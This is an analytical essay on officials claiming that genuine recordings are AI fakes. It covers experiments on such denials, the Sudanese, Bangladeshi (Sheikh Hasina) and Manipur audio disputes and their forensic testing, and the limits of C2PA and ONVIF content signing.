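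The participants in that experiment also only read about the scandal. Neither the American nor the German team compared an AI claim with a plain denial after people had watched a video, though sceptics and their critics disagree mostly about video.

Experiments on police footage give the sceptics some indirect support. Discover Magazine's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled* describes one in which volunteers watched footage of an arrest. Some also received a falsified police report saying that the arrested man had struck the officer and had a knife, though the footage showed no sign of either. The report still misled people who had watched the footage, and those who identified more with the police relied on it more. A police force may therefore be able to weaken a recording's effect by confidently giving a false account of what it shows, without disputing that it is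 genuine. Federal officials tried roughly this in Minneapolis in January 2026, though without much success.

Anderson (2025) used two experiments with 1,580 people to test how the public judges an officer whose report on a use of force conflicts with body-camera footage, but the officer does not call the footage fake. There still seems to be no experiment in which a police force or ministry blames AI for genuine footage, so the evidence on officials has to come from studies of politicians.

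### Whether people come to think the recording is fake

Chesney and Citron assume that a denial works by making people doubt the recording. The American team expected this too, but in most of their experiments the claims had no clear effect on belief in the scandal. They suspected that their question was ambiguous, so in the last experiment, which used only written reports, they quoted the politician's words and asked whether the politician "really said" them. Of those who saw no response from the politician, 44% believed it. After the claims, 36% or 35% did, depending on the version, and more people said they were unsure. That is a real loss of belief, though most people who would otherwise have believed the story presumably still did.

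The German participants also rated whether the clip had been manipulated, on a scale where 4 meant undecided. Those who read the deepfake claim gave ratings 0.94 points higher than those who read the apology. Grohmann and colleagues estimated how much of the politicians' advantage came through this suspicion. Each extra point of suspicion went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.20, about a sixth of the total 1.22-point gap in leadership ratings. Something else accounts for the other five-sixths, and the obvious candidate is the damage that confessing did to the politicians' ratings.

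Even the sixth is uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned the statements but not whether participants suspected the clip was fake, so some may have called it fake because they had already warmed to the politician.

The German study also had a more worrying result than its main finding. People who watched the Texas clip and then read an apology for it still rated it 4.09 for manipulation, just on the suspicious side of undecided, even though, as far as they knew, the politician had admitted it was real. A slurred speech full of pauses may look like a bad fake. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) found that appearance alone can make a genuine video less credible. In experiments run in 2023, viewers found a real educational video about viruses less credible when a faint, slightly mistimed copy was laid over the picture, although nobody had cast doubt on it.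 The researchers chose this distortion because it did not look like tampering.

The American experiments used clips of politicians speaking, but officials most need a denial for footage such as a beating filmed at night, which is usually dark and shaky. If viewers already trust such footage less, an official can more easily convince them that it is AI-made. This is an inference, because Wegmann and colleagues didn't test a denial.

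Even a successful denial may not fully protect the official's reputation, though. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of manipulated clips of politicians led by Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam. The clips lowered support for their targets even when viewers suspected that they were fake, and fact-checks did not undo all of the harm. If people react to genuine footage in the same way, some of the damage will remain even among viewers who believe the denial.

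### How long the doubt lasts

Alimardani and Rigot think a denial does its harm in the days before a correction arrives. The best evidence on how long the effect lasts comes from a Dutch study, Hameleers and Marquart's *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (2023), which showed 788 people a genuine clip of the European politician Frans Timmermans talking about climate policy. Some then read an invented fact-check that called the clip either a deepfake or factually inaccurate. Both labels made the clip less credible, and the effect remained three days later. In a pilot test with 108 people, the average credibility rating was 4.37 out of 7 without a label and 3.78 after the deepfake label.

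Participants believed the deepfake label less than the milder one, but the two labels reduced their trust in the messenger's video by about the same amount. An accusation can evidently lower trust in a recording without being very convincing itself, which is roughly what Alimardani and Rigot claim. But the participants' views on climate policy did not change.

One reason for caution is that the accusation came from what looked like a neutral fact-checker, whom people have more reason to trust than a minister caught on tape. Another is that the clip wasn't incriminating. The results were also noisy. At the first stage, three of the five groups had seen the clip without any label, so their ratings should have matched, but two of the three differed significantly from each other. The deepfake group scored clearly below only two of these three unlabelled groups.

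Nobody corrected the false label during those three days. The American team found that a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the gain in support. But that gain was small and borderline, and the fact-check came immediately, which a newsroom checking a real clip can't manage. Neither team tested the "interval of doubt", which would mean letting a false denial stand for several days, correcting it, and then checking whether any doubt was left.

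Repeated denials are harder still to study, and the nearest evidence is a survey from Sudan. War broke out there in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Early in the war, the army's supporters spread the story that he was dead and that any footage of him alive was AI-made, and well-known politicians endorsed it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports. Of 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead, 52.6% believed the video was real. The other 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure.

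That is far more doubt about genuine video than the American experiments produced. But the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the doubt came from hearing the claim repeatedly. Many Sudanese also wanted the story to be true. A third of the 557 people surveyed said the news of his death had made them happy.

### A denial that failed in public

In July 2023 another Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, blamed AI for a leaked recording of his voice. In it he and two other political figures discussed the 2018 revolution and some of its leaders in terms that angered many people. Ardol posted a "joint public statement" on X, arguing that samples of their voices were publicly available and that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate, including a dead man's, an allusion to Hemedti. Investigations found that the recording was authentic.

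Mohamed collected 105 of the most-liked replies and sorted them by whether the writer accepted the statement that AI had made the recording. The writer distrusted it in 91.4% of the replies, was unsure in 2.9% and accepted it in 1.9%. About a third of the reasons people gave were technical. These people thought AI could not manage overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Others told Ardol to stand by his words or said they had known his character for years, and one thought he wasn't important enough to fake.

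This apparent failure probably had more to do with Ardol than with AI claims in general. Mohamed compared the replies with those to an actual fake, a cloned voice of the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, that the broadcaster Jonny Gould posted in March 2024. Most people (82.1%) distrusted that post too, but only 10.3% of their reasons mentioned AI, and far more were attacks on Gould. Some people thought the recording was real and defended what the general seemed to be ordering. In both cases, people seem to have judged largely by what they thought of the person posting.

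Counting replies also has serious limits as a measure of belief:

- People who reply are more political and more vocal than people who only read, and X's algorithm influences who sees a post at all.
- Ranking replies by likes favours the majority view, so it can hide people who quietly accepted the denial.
- Nobody asked these people whether they believed the recording. Mohamed had to infer it, and left out replies containing profanity, which may have removed some of the angriest.

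The replies show that Ardol's denial was poorly received in public, but not that it persuaded only 1.9% of the people who read it. The technical reasons for doubting the denial are also weaker now, because trained Czech examiners mistake some cloned voices for real ones. Someone who heard the same recording today would have less reason to think it too good to be fake.

### A study that would settle it

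The American experiments ended in November 2022, just before image and video generators became widely available, and the German one took place in early 2024. Fakes have improved since then. In a 2026 test by Shykula and colleagues, viewers caught 74.5% of the fakes in a collection built mainly from older face swaps and talking heads, but only about half of the new ones. In 2022, somebody who thought that a clear video must be real was usually right. According to Brookings, the American team warned that false deepfake claims might become more persuasive as awareness of deepfakes grew. Their finding that such claims mostly fail against video may therefore be out of date, though it may still hold because the public has since heard plenty of false denials.

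A new experiment should use genuine footage of an official doing something wrong, such as a police officer hitting somebody who is lying still. The researchers would randomly assign each participant one of four police responses: no comment, a denial that it happened, a claim that AI made the video, or an admission that the officer was at fault. Comparing the AI claim with the plain denial would show what blaming AI adds. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.06 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 4,400 people for each response, more than four times as many as the American team had.

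An experiment on false denials should show some participants a convincing fake, which the police force truthfully disowns, instead of real footage. Otherwise it can only show that denials are persuasive, and true denials ought to persuade people. Chesney and Citron describe a harm in which people lose the ability to tell true denials from false ones, and measuring it means comparing how often people accept each.

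The footage should also vary, with some people seeing a single dark clip from an anonymous account and others seeing the same event from several angles. If the AI claim worked better than the plain denial only against the single clip, both sides would be partly right, since the claim would help in a case like Shiraz but not in one like Minneapolis. If it worked no better against either kind of footage, the sceptics would have a strong case.

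The researchers should also ask what people would do, such as whether they would suspend the officer or sign a petition for an inquiry. Measuring support for a politician doesn't capture this, because an official escapes consequences when nobody acts, even if their support does not rise. Since people often decide such things together, a group format would help. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* describes how the TRUE project recorded a fictional trial built around a real video of an air strike in Yemen, showed it to mock jurors and transcribed their deliberations. Researchers could use the same method to test whether one juror's suspicion that a video is AI-generated spreads to the others.

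Finally, the same participants should come back over several weeks, hear more denials from the same police force, and learn at different times which were false. After repeated lies, people might stop believing the force, or they might become unsure about every recording. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects by testing a single denial.

Even this design would leave out serving officials, who matter most. The American team used former politicians to avoid influencing real elections, and researchers would have the same reason not to attribute invented statements to a serving minister. An existing survey that questions the same people every month could partly fill this gap. When a serving official next claims that a genuine recording was made with AI, the researchers would have each person's earlier opinion of that official, and could ask again before and after the correction.

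## Can a recording be tested fairly when the state is a party?

In experiments, researchers know which clips are genuine. In a real dispute somebody has to find out, and when the government is a party, a government laboratory often does the testing. In Bangladesh, the state used phone recordings to convict a fallen prime minister, whose party called them fake. In India, a human rights group wants a former state chief minister investigated based on leaked tapes, which the government says were manipulated. The Bangladeshi prosecutors could draw on the state's own files, whereas the Indian group had copies whose history was uncertain.

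### The call of 18 July 2024

In the summer of 2024, protests in Bangladesh over civil service job quotas grew into an uprising against Sheikh Hasina's 15-year rule. UN investigators say up to 1,400 people died. Hasina fled to India on 5 August. The state's National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre (NTMC) had recorded many of her own calls. In one, on 18 July, she said she had authorised her forces to "use lethal weapons" and shoot protesters wherever they found them. A copy appeared online in March 2025, and the BBC could not establish who had leaked it (*Ex-Bangladesh leader authorised deadly crackdown, leaked audio suggests*, 2025).

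The man on the other end was Sheikh Fazle Noor Taposh, a relative of Hasina's and then a mayor in Dhaka. Hasina apparently knew the state was listening. The chief prosecutor told Al Jazeera's *‘Shoot them’* (2025) that when callers warned her about talking on the phone, she replied that she knew about the recording and that it was "no problem".

Prosecutors had a copy before the leak. Digibanglatech.news' *Audio Allegations* (2025) reports the testimony of Tanvir Hasan Zoha, an investigator who seized 69 clips of Hasina's calls from the NTMC on 23 December 2024, along with call records for three phone numbers. He put the Taposh call on a DVD and sent it, with known samples of both voices, to the forensic laboratory of the police Criminal Investigation Department (CID). On 16 January an inspector there confirmed that the voices were Hasina's and Taposh's.

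### What the audio examiners looked for

The BBC gave the leaked copy to Earshot, a group of audio forensics experts. Using several kinds of clues, they found no evidence of editing and thought it highly unlikely that software had generated the speech.

Mains electricity in Bangladesh alternates about 50 times a second, and nearby equipment can leave a faint hum at that frequency in a recording. The frequency drifts slightly all the time, so cutting out a sentence usually makes the hum jump at the join. An examiner with a log of the grid's frequency can sometimes work out when a recording was made. Earshot found the hum throughout the leaked file.

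Examiners also measure the noise floor, the level of background sound beneath the speech, because it tends to change where a phrase has been pasted in from another recording. Earshot found the noise floor consistent. It then studied the rhythm and intonation of Hasina's speech and the sound of her breathing, which can reveal a clone or a clumsy splice, and found no traces of synthesis.

However, Earshot also concluded that somebody had probably played the call through a speaker in a room and recorded it there, which weakens some of the other findings. Phone calls usually carry little sound as low as 50 cycles a second, so much of the hum may have come from that room. If so, an unbroken hum would show that nobody had cut the second recording, but somebody could have edited the call before playing it. A steady background in the room could also hide changes in the original, and re-recording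 can blur the faint patterns that speech generators leave. The tests of the speech itself therefore matter most, but they can be wrong, as when trained Czech examiners accepted some commercial clones as real.

A voice match does even less to rule out a clone, because a clone is made to match the speaker's voice. The tribunal that tried Hasina said the CID had also found that the calls were not AI-generated. But neither the account of Zoha's testimony nor The Daily Star's *July uprising*, which reports a CID inspector's testimony in a related case, explains how the laboratory ruled out AI.

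The better evidence came from outside the audio. The Daily Star's *'Shoot directly'* reports that the Dhaka newspaper obtained documents showing that the call took place on 18 July, to a number registered with the Prime Minister's Office that Hasina had used since at least 2019. A second outside group, the Tech Global Institute, examined the recording for the newspaper and also found no sign of alteration. The day after the call, the general secretary of Hasina's party, the Awami League, told journalists that there was a "shoot-at-sight" order. The national police chief later testified that Hasina had given such an order, though he was a co-defendant who received five years in prison after cooperating. A forger would have had to make a fake call consistent with all of this, so the recording is very probably genuine.

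The party's denials were inconsistent. A spokesperson told the BBC that the party could not confirm whether the tape was authentic. Another official told The Daily Star that it was "fabricated and AI-generated", while the party told Al Jazeera that it was "cherry-picked, doctored or both". If the recording was only cherry-picked, Hasina did say the words. A denial that covers every possibility is hard to disprove and gives an examiner no specific claim to test.

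### How the tribunal tested the recordings

The International Crimes Tribunal, a Bangladeshi court, tried Hasina in her absence, heard 54 witnesses over 28 working days and sentenced her to death on 17 November 2025 for crimes against humanity. Her state-appointed lawyer, Amir Hossain, had no instructions from her and called no witnesses, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported. The journalist David Bergman writes in Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina trial* that Hossain claimed AI had created the calls but did not arrange an independent test. According to Islam and Rubel's *Ousted Bangladesh PM Sheikh Hasina sentenced to death for crimes against humanity* (2025), the judges answered that the defence had given no grounds for its doubts and that the police laboratory had found the calls genuine.

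The judges had little reason to accept the AI claim on the evidence they heard, but nobody independent of the prosecuting government had tested the state's evidence in court. Zoha had seized the clips from the NTMC, picked out the important calls and sent the police their voice samples. He was also a prosecutor in the tribunal and testified as the 53rd prosecution witness. The Financial Express' *‘Hasina ordered firing from helicopter’* reports that he gave an expert opinion that the voice was Hasina's. He may have done every step honestly, but a mistake at one step would have affected the later ones.

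Zoha defended the work in an interview for *How Digital Evidence Proved the July Uprising War-Crimes Case* (Haq, 2025), saying that his team computed hashes when it seized material, documented the chain of custody and never relied on a single clip without other proof. These are sound practices, but a hash computed in December 2024 cannot show whether a file was altered between July and December. The NTMC held the recordings for those five months, and the government that controlled the agency fell in August.

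Arafat Hosen Khan, a barrister and visiting fellow at the London School of Economics, objects that the judges held no *voir dire*, a preliminary hearing on whether to admit evidence. His *Accountability as Instrument* adds that the prosecution never had to show a legal basis for intercepting the calls. This privacy argument is awkward for Hasina because her own government intercepted them. The missing hearing matters more for testing the recordings, since the judges could have used it to make the prosecution explain how each file got from the NTMC's system to a disc before anyone played it in court. Instead, the tribunal heard four of the calls during a live broadcast.

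The defence also had little time. According to The Report's *David Bergman questions fairness in Sheikh Hasina’s trial in absentia*, Hossain received the prosecution's evidence five weeks before the trial, represented two defendants and did not ask for more time. A lawyer in that position could hardly have had 69 clips tested, even with the money.

In another case, two defendants, former law minister Anisul Huq and former Hasina adviser Salman F. Rahman, did ask for foreign experts to compare the voices on a call that prosecutors were using against them. On 4 January 2026 the tribunal refused, saying there was no scope for such testing "at this stage", which may have left room for a test later in the trial (The Business Standard, *ICT rejects Anisul-Salman's plea to test call recordings by foreign experts*). Six weeks earlier, Zoha had told Haq that "anyone can verify" the recordings. In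 July 2025 another prosecutor had welcomed the BBC's outside check, which supported the prosecution, saying it would make Hasina's trial more transparent and promising to submit it as evidence (digibanglatech.news, *Verified Hasina Phone Clip to Strengthen Trial Transparency*, 2025).

### A genuine call with a disputed meaning

The weakest part of the judgment concerns a call that may well be authentic. On 14 July 2024 Hasina spoke to the vice-chancellor of Dhaka University about the protesters, and the judges concluded from the recording that she had already ordered the students' killing. The police laboratory found this recording authentic too, according to bdnews24.com's *Appeal unheard, extradition stuck a year after Sheikh Hasina’s death sentence* (2026).

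Bergman disputes this in Prothom Alo's *Full ICT Tribunal judgment raises more questions about Hasina-Maksud conversation*. Hasina said that she had hanged the Razakars (the Bangladeshi term for those who collaborated with Pakistan in the 1971 war) and would do the same to the protesters. She then used a Bangla phrase that can mean "I have told them", "I have already said" or "I have already ordered". The judges translated it as an order in their findings, but the full transcript in the same judgment has "I have told you". They did not explain the difference. Bergman adds that the executions Hasina mentioned had followed trials, and that the police chief never spoke of an order to kill on 14 July.

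Bergman doesn't think Hasina was innocent. He considers the order of 18 July well supported, and says her conviction on the other two charges does not depend entirely on the earlier call. But the first charge, for which she received life imprisonment, relies heavily on it. No audio test could have resolved this dispute, which needed a defence lawyer to challenge the translation in detail. Hossain instead focused on arguing that AI had made the calls. A weak claim of fakery can harm the person who makes it by taking the place of a better argument.

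A new test in court now looks unlikely. Hasina remains in India and missed the 30-day limit for an appeal. The state has appealed to replace her life sentence with a second death sentence, but a year after the verdict its appeal had no hearing date. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Manab Zamin (2026), the chief prosecutor rejected a suggested retrial in November 2026, saying that Bangladesh had repealed the law that allowed one.

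Lawyers for an Awami League politician have since given journalists a recording in which one of the tribunal's own prosecutors purportedly offered to secure their client's bail for 10 million taka (about $82,000). The prosecutor resigned. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the chief prosecutor's office had not finished its own investigation by late July 2026. By contrast, the same office had the police examine Hasina's voice within weeks.

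### The Manipur tapes

Ethnic violence between the Meitei majority and the Kuki-Zo hill communities broke out in Manipur, in north-eastern India, in May 2023 and left more than 250 people dead. A whistle-blower alleged that N. Biren Singh, then the state's chief minister, had been recorded discussing his part in the violence at a private meeting. NDTV's *Forensic Report Shows Biren Singh Tapes Were Manipulated* (2026) describes the allegation that Singh admitted on tape to having "fuelled insurgency" and protected people who looted weapons. The Manipur government called the recordings doctored.

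The Kuki Organisation for Human Rights Trust asked India's Supreme Court for a court-monitored investigation. The National Forensic Sciences University (NFSU) in Gujarat, which did most of the tests, is a government institution. Some of the apparent disagreement between the examiners arises because they have not all worked on the same audio.

| Audio | Examiner | Is the voice Singh's? | Had anyone edited it? |
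|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked clip, which the petitioners say was the full 48 minutes | Truth Labs, a private laboratory | 93% probability of a match | No finding reported |
| Four exhibits, report of October 2025 | NFSU | No opinion | Signs of modification and tampering |
| 48-minute clip, 2026 | NFSU | Could not determine | An edited part of a longer recording |
| Recording of 2 hours 26 minutes, report of July 2026 | NFSU | No finding in NDTV's account | Altered; government counsel said 41 times |

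Each side blamed the other for the bad copies. The petitioners accused the Manipur police of sending the laboratory edited versions. The state's lawyer said the petitioners had not handed over the 48-minute file until after a hearing in December 2025. The petitioners' lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, replied that the file had been available since the case began, but that no court order had required him to give it to the government. Newsreel Asia (2026), which reported these exchanges, described the 48-minute file as the full recording, as everyone in court then did, but it turned out to be about a third of the full recording.

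The judges also changed what they wanted tested. In August 2025 they complained that a government laboratory was trying to establish whether the clips were authentic, when they had asked only whether the voices matched. One of them called the exercise "misdirected", according to The Wire (2025), the news site that had published the tapes the year before. In January 2026 the judges asked the NFSU to determine both whether the clips were authentic and whether the voices matched.

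On 7 August 2026 the central government asked the court to dismiss the petition. *Biren Singh Audio Clips Manipulated, Says NFSU Analysis* (Bakshi, 2026) reported that the court ordered the NFSU's latest findings to be given to the petitioners. The judges had copies of the six-page report sent to both sides and adjourned the case. No later ruling on the tapes appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and nobody has shown in court whose voice is on them.

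### "Edited" does not mean "not his voice"

The government argued in August that the court should dismiss the case because somebody had altered the file, but an alteration doesn't show that Singh never said the words. A whistle-blower might alter a recording by removing his own voice so that nobody could identify him, or by joining two files because the phone stopped halfway, and Singh might still have said everything attributed to him. A recording with no edits could also be an impersonation.

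Editing can destroy a recording's value as evidence, though. Someone could join parts of two sentences to create an admission Singh never made, using only his own words. A voice comparison would then correctly identify the voice as his, but the result would be misleading. Filtering, pitch changes and heavy compression can also distort the features that examiners compare, so the NFSU may have had good reason to refuse an opinion on the first clips.

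A fair test depends on where the alterations are and what kind they are. If there are 41 in a recording of 146 minutes, the stretches between them average about three and a half minutes, which is plenty of speech for a comparison unless someone processed the sound throughout. An examiner could compare the voice in each stretch separately, then check whether the alleged admission falls inside one stretch or across a join. In its account of the hearing, NDTV does not say whether the NFSU did this. Government counsel said the figure of 41 came from a doctor at a central forensic laboratory, so the judges would need to see how it relates to the NFSU's report.

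According to Newsreel Asia, Truth Labs arrived at the 93% figure by comparing the leaked audio with two public videos of Singh, measuring features such as pitch, loudness and rhythm. It then estimated how likely two different people would be to produce such similar patterns. The chance that the speaker is Singh also depends on the other evidence, though a lay reader will probably take it to be 93%.

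If the examiners began with even odds, a result of 93% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 13, meaning that the audio fits one speaker 13 times better than two. A judge who initially gave Singh a one-in-ten chance of being the speaker should then end at about 60%. In the Czech study of voice examiners described earlier, one commercial clone received a ratio of 14.9. Ratios from different methods aren't strictly comparable, but a score of this size would not rule out a clone. The April 2026 order at least improved the comparison by using samples that Singh accepts as his own voice.

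Testing copies lets each side avoid an unfavourable conclusion. The government can truthfully call a copy altered without saying whether Singh spoke the words, which is as useful to him as a denial and safer. The petitioners can answer any bad result by saying that the laboratory had the wrong file and producing a longer one. They may be right, but they have already called a 48-minute file the full recording, so they will find it harder to persuade anyone that the version lasting 2 hours 26 minutes is complete.

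### What a fair test would need

Examiners should start from the original recording wherever it survives. In the Hasina case, that means the recording in the NTMC's system, with the logs of when it was made and who opened it afterwards. An outside laboratory could compare it with the leaked copy. A match would not rule out a forgery inside the NTMC, but the logs and the phone companies' records would make one much harder to hide. In the Manipur case, the original is presumably on a phone or recorder. Handing over that device could identify the whistle-blower to the government he accuses, so someone other than the police would have to receive it.

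The laboratory should not depend on either party. Bhushan objected that the NFSU was a government laboratory, and Justice Sanjay Kumar replied that it was supposed to be the country's premier one. Both points are reasonable, since a competent laboratory can still have a conflict of interest. Truth Labs also has a conflict if the petitioners paid for its report. Indian courts send smaller disputes to government examiners too. In October 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the forensic laboratory of the Central Bureau of Investigation, a federal police agency, to examine a phone recording that a man said might be an AI clone of his voice (Webindia123, *Delhi HC orders CBIs CFSL to examine disputed audio in BPTP case*, 2026).

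Each side could choose a laboratory, and both laboratories could test identical files. A foreign laboratory is another option, but its examiner may not know the language well enough to judge an accent or an odd turn of phrase. The court could hide the disputed clip among genuine recordings and clones of the same speaker, as the Czech researchers did with their examiner. The results would show how often each laboratory was wrong about this voice, and examiners who did not know which clip was disputed would find it harder to favour either side.

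Examiners should also publish enough of their methods for somebody else to repeat the work. For an altered recording, they should list the time and type of each alteration and why they think it was deliberate. Six pages could hold such a list, though not much explanation. Courts can question the methods too. In February 2024, a lawyer at the International Criminal Court asked an expert on phone-location records whether the quality standard in his report was his own or his profession's, according to the ICC (2024) transcript. Hossain could have asked the CID's examiners the same question about the standard they used to exclude AI.

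Finally, both sides need the same files, and the time and money to examine them. India's Supreme Court did better than the Bangladeshi tribunal on this point, because it gave both sides the NFSU's report before deciding anything. Hasina's lawyer did not receive a copy of the full judgment because the law made no provision for it, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, although the text was posted on the chief prosecutor's website.

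The judges could have appointed an expert themselves to carry out a test in Hasina's absence, though the tribunal's defenders can say that she could have come home and demanded one. The authorities could still give the NTMC's files to an outside laboratory while she stays in India. The recording of 18 July would probably pass.

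## What a signed recording proves and leaves open

Examiners of the Hasina and Manipur recordings had copies without a reliable history, so they had to infer each file's history from clues in the sound and from outside records. A camera that signs its recordings can supply that history from the start, but an official can still dispute much about a recording with a valid signature.

### From the camera to the viewer

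C2PA revises its standard often. Version 2.3 came out in January 2026 and version 2.4, which Dashti cites, in April. In the January text, C2PA (2026) describes what happens when someone takes a photograph with a camera that supports the standard:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture.
2. It writes a set of statements, called assertions, which can include the camera model, the location, a thumbnail and the hash.
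3. It lists these statements in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It bundles the statements, the claim and the signature into a "manifest" and embeds this in the image file. C2PA's everyday name for a manifest is a Content Credential.

A viewer's software checks the signature, recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signer's certificate, in which an authority vouches for the key. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities that issue certificates to signing cameras and software, much as web browsers keep lists of authorities for websites. It keeps another for time-stamping services, which independently confirm that a signature existed at a given time.

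If a photo editor crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program keeps the camera's manifest and adds its own, with an entry for the crop, a new hash and a new signature. Readers can check the published picture only against the newest hash, because the uncropped original usually isn't included with it. When the editor imports the picture, the program checks the camera's manifest and records the result, as C2PA explains in its guide to the standard. Readers have to trust that result unless the newspaper can produce the original.

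The history can also have gaps. If someone crops a picture in a program that does not support the standard, the program adds no entry for the crop. If someone then opens the cropped picture in a supporting program and signs it, C2PA treats the new signer as vouching for the crop as well. The signer is normally a device or a program, and the core standard does not cover the identity of the person using it.

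### Signing surveillance video

Surveillance cameras need a different method because they produce a continuous stream, from which police usually want a few minutes. ONVIF, an industry body that writes common standards for networked security cameras, joined C2PA as a liaison member in June 2025, according to Security Today's *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video* (2025). ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) describes its own signing method. Manufacturers can already test it, and the final version is expected at the end of 2026, according to ONVIF's Q&A, *Media Signing Add-on*. The camera maker Axis already sells cameras with a similar feature (Axis white paper, 2026).

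Both methods build on how cameras compress video. A camera stores a complete picture every so often and, in between, only what has changed. Each complete picture and the changes that follow it form a group. Under ONVIF's method, the camera hashes each frame together with the hash of the group's complete picture, so moving a frame into another group breaks the match. It then hashes the list of frame hashes, adds the group's start and end times, a running number and the hash of the previous group's first frame, and signs the result. ONVIF recommends signing a group in parts if it lasts longer than five seconds. The signatures sit in the video stream as data that ordinary players ignore.

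Axis also attaches a report, typically once an hour, showing that the signing key is locked inside the hardware of a particular camera. An intruder who breaks into the camera's software should therefore be unable to copy the key.

A program that checks a video under ONVIF's method returns one of four results:

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Authentic | Every frame matches, in the right order |
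| Authentic with missing units | The frames that remain match, but some are gone |
| Not signed | The file contains no signatures |
| Not authentic | Anything else, including an altered frame |

Verifying a signed recording reveals an edited frame or a cut in the middle of a clip. It doesn't reveal a late start or an early finish, because ONVIF designed the method so that users can export any stretch of a recording and still verify it. Police need this feature, but it also lets an agency release a verifiable clip that stops just before the part that matters.

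The video from the jail where Jeffrey Epstein died illustrates what signatures can and cannot prove. An FBI agent made it by playing the footage and recording the screen. The recording would not have kept any camera signatures, so a checker would have reported "not signed", and the Justice Department could hardly have called the file "full raw". If the department had instead exported two signed clips, their start and end times would have shown the gap of about a minute between them. The signatures could not have shown why the minute was missing or what happened in it.

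ONVIF's specification has several limits that matter for footage of officials:

- It does not cover sound, though a later version may. Someone could replace the audio of an arrest, and a checker would still report the pictures as authentic.
- The last seconds of an exported clip may have no signature, because the camera signs each group only after it ends.
- The camera leaves some technical data unsigned, although that data can affect how the video looks. ONVIF says it is excluded "until there is a solution for it".

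### Staged scenes, dishonest signers and missing footage

A signature cannot show that a scene was real. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the C2PA standard, acknowledges in its *Frequently-asked questions* that a camera cannot analyse what it photographs and won't flag an AI-generated image in front of it. Somebody could display an AI-generated picture on a good screen, photograph it with a signing camera and get a valid record. The same method would have worked for Eugène Appert's finished montages of the Paris Commune. The C2PA standard allows a record to include a depth map, which might reveal a flat screen if the camera recorded depth.

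In its questions and answers, ONVIF tells lawyers and police that signing proves a video is unaltered since it left the camera's sensor. In the specification, it promises only that nobody has manipulated the video since it left the device. The signing device can be an encoder, a box that converts the signal from a separate camera, and it would sign whatever signal reached it, including a fake.

A signature also doesn't show that the person holding the key is honest. C2PA's trust list covers products, not the people who use them. A police force could stage a re-enactment in front of a signing camera and present the recording as the original arrest. It might also be able to set the camera's clock wrongly, so that the camera signs the wrong time. ONVIF lets a camera's owner install their own signing key alongside the manufacturer's, so it also matters who holds the key.

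Axis argues that a signature can prove a video is authentic without proof of its chain of custody. That is largely right about whether the pictures have changed, but a court would still want to know who chose the clip and what else the camera recorded that day.

The third gap is whatever nobody recorded or released. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, makes the general point that checking a signature cannot reveal events that were never recorded. If an officer switches on a body camera after the first punch, the footage will be genuine and validly signed, but misleading because it leaves out how the violence began.

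Signing is also optional. According to Axis' developer guide, *Signed Video*, operators can switch it on or off for a channel or a single stream. The manual for Axis body cameras warns that users can verify a recording only if signing was on when the camera made it. An agency that left signing off could later say truthfully that it cannot verify its footage, including footage it would like to disown.

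C2PA's standard even allows details to be deliberately removed from a recording's provenance record. In an example from its guide, a human rights defender films police violence, and an organisation removes the details that identify the defender before using the footage in court. The new record must declare that something was removed. An agency could use the same feature to hide an inconvenient location, but viewers would at least know to ask what was missing.

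A simple badge shows none of these limits. C2PA expects viewing software to mark verified content with an icon, and many people will probably take the icon to mean that the recorded event happened. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends letting people inspect and challenge the record instead of reducing it to a badge.

### Lost records and false ones

Signatures often don't survive sharing. WhatsApp strips metadata by default, according to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, so a signed photograph can reach its recipient unsigned. They also report that since February 2026 India has forbidden platforms to let anyone remove provenance markers from synthetic media, but that rule would not protect the signature on a genuine clip.

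A genuine surveillance video can fail an authenticity check. If a file loses all its signatures, ONVIF's checker correctly reports "not signed". If it loses only some, the checker can report "not authentic", the same verdict it gives a doctored video. Suppose an employee leaks a genuine clip that an app damaged in transit. The agency could run the official checker and publish the verdict without mentioning that ordinary handling can produce it.

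C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and help viewers find it. The camera or editing program can add an invisible watermark to the picture that points to the stored copy. Software can also compute a fingerprint, a description of the picture that stays roughly the same after compression, and search the repository for a match.

Neither link is as exact as a hash. A watermark holds a short code, which an unmarked file can match by chance. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of these tools, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of such a match. An unmarked file has a 1 in 65,536 chance of exactly matching a 16-bit code. That is above the limit, so a code needs at least 20 bits.

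Fingerprints also match near-duplicates, so an altered copy can lead a viewer to the record of the genuine original. A viewer who sees only that a record exists may take the copy as genuine, but comparing the two pictures can reveal the alteration. If Kristi Noem's photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest had been signed, a search for the White House's version, which showed Levy Armstrong crying, might have found the original's manifest, with a thumbnail showing her neutral expression.

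Nikon had a different kind of failure in 2025. Its Z6III camera could sign photographs, but a user found a loophole in its multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. The mode accepted an outside image as one of the shots, and the camera then signed the combination as its own. Software checking such a picture would have found a valid signature, even though the record of the picture's origin was false. Nikon suspended its signing service that September and revoked the certificates it had issued.

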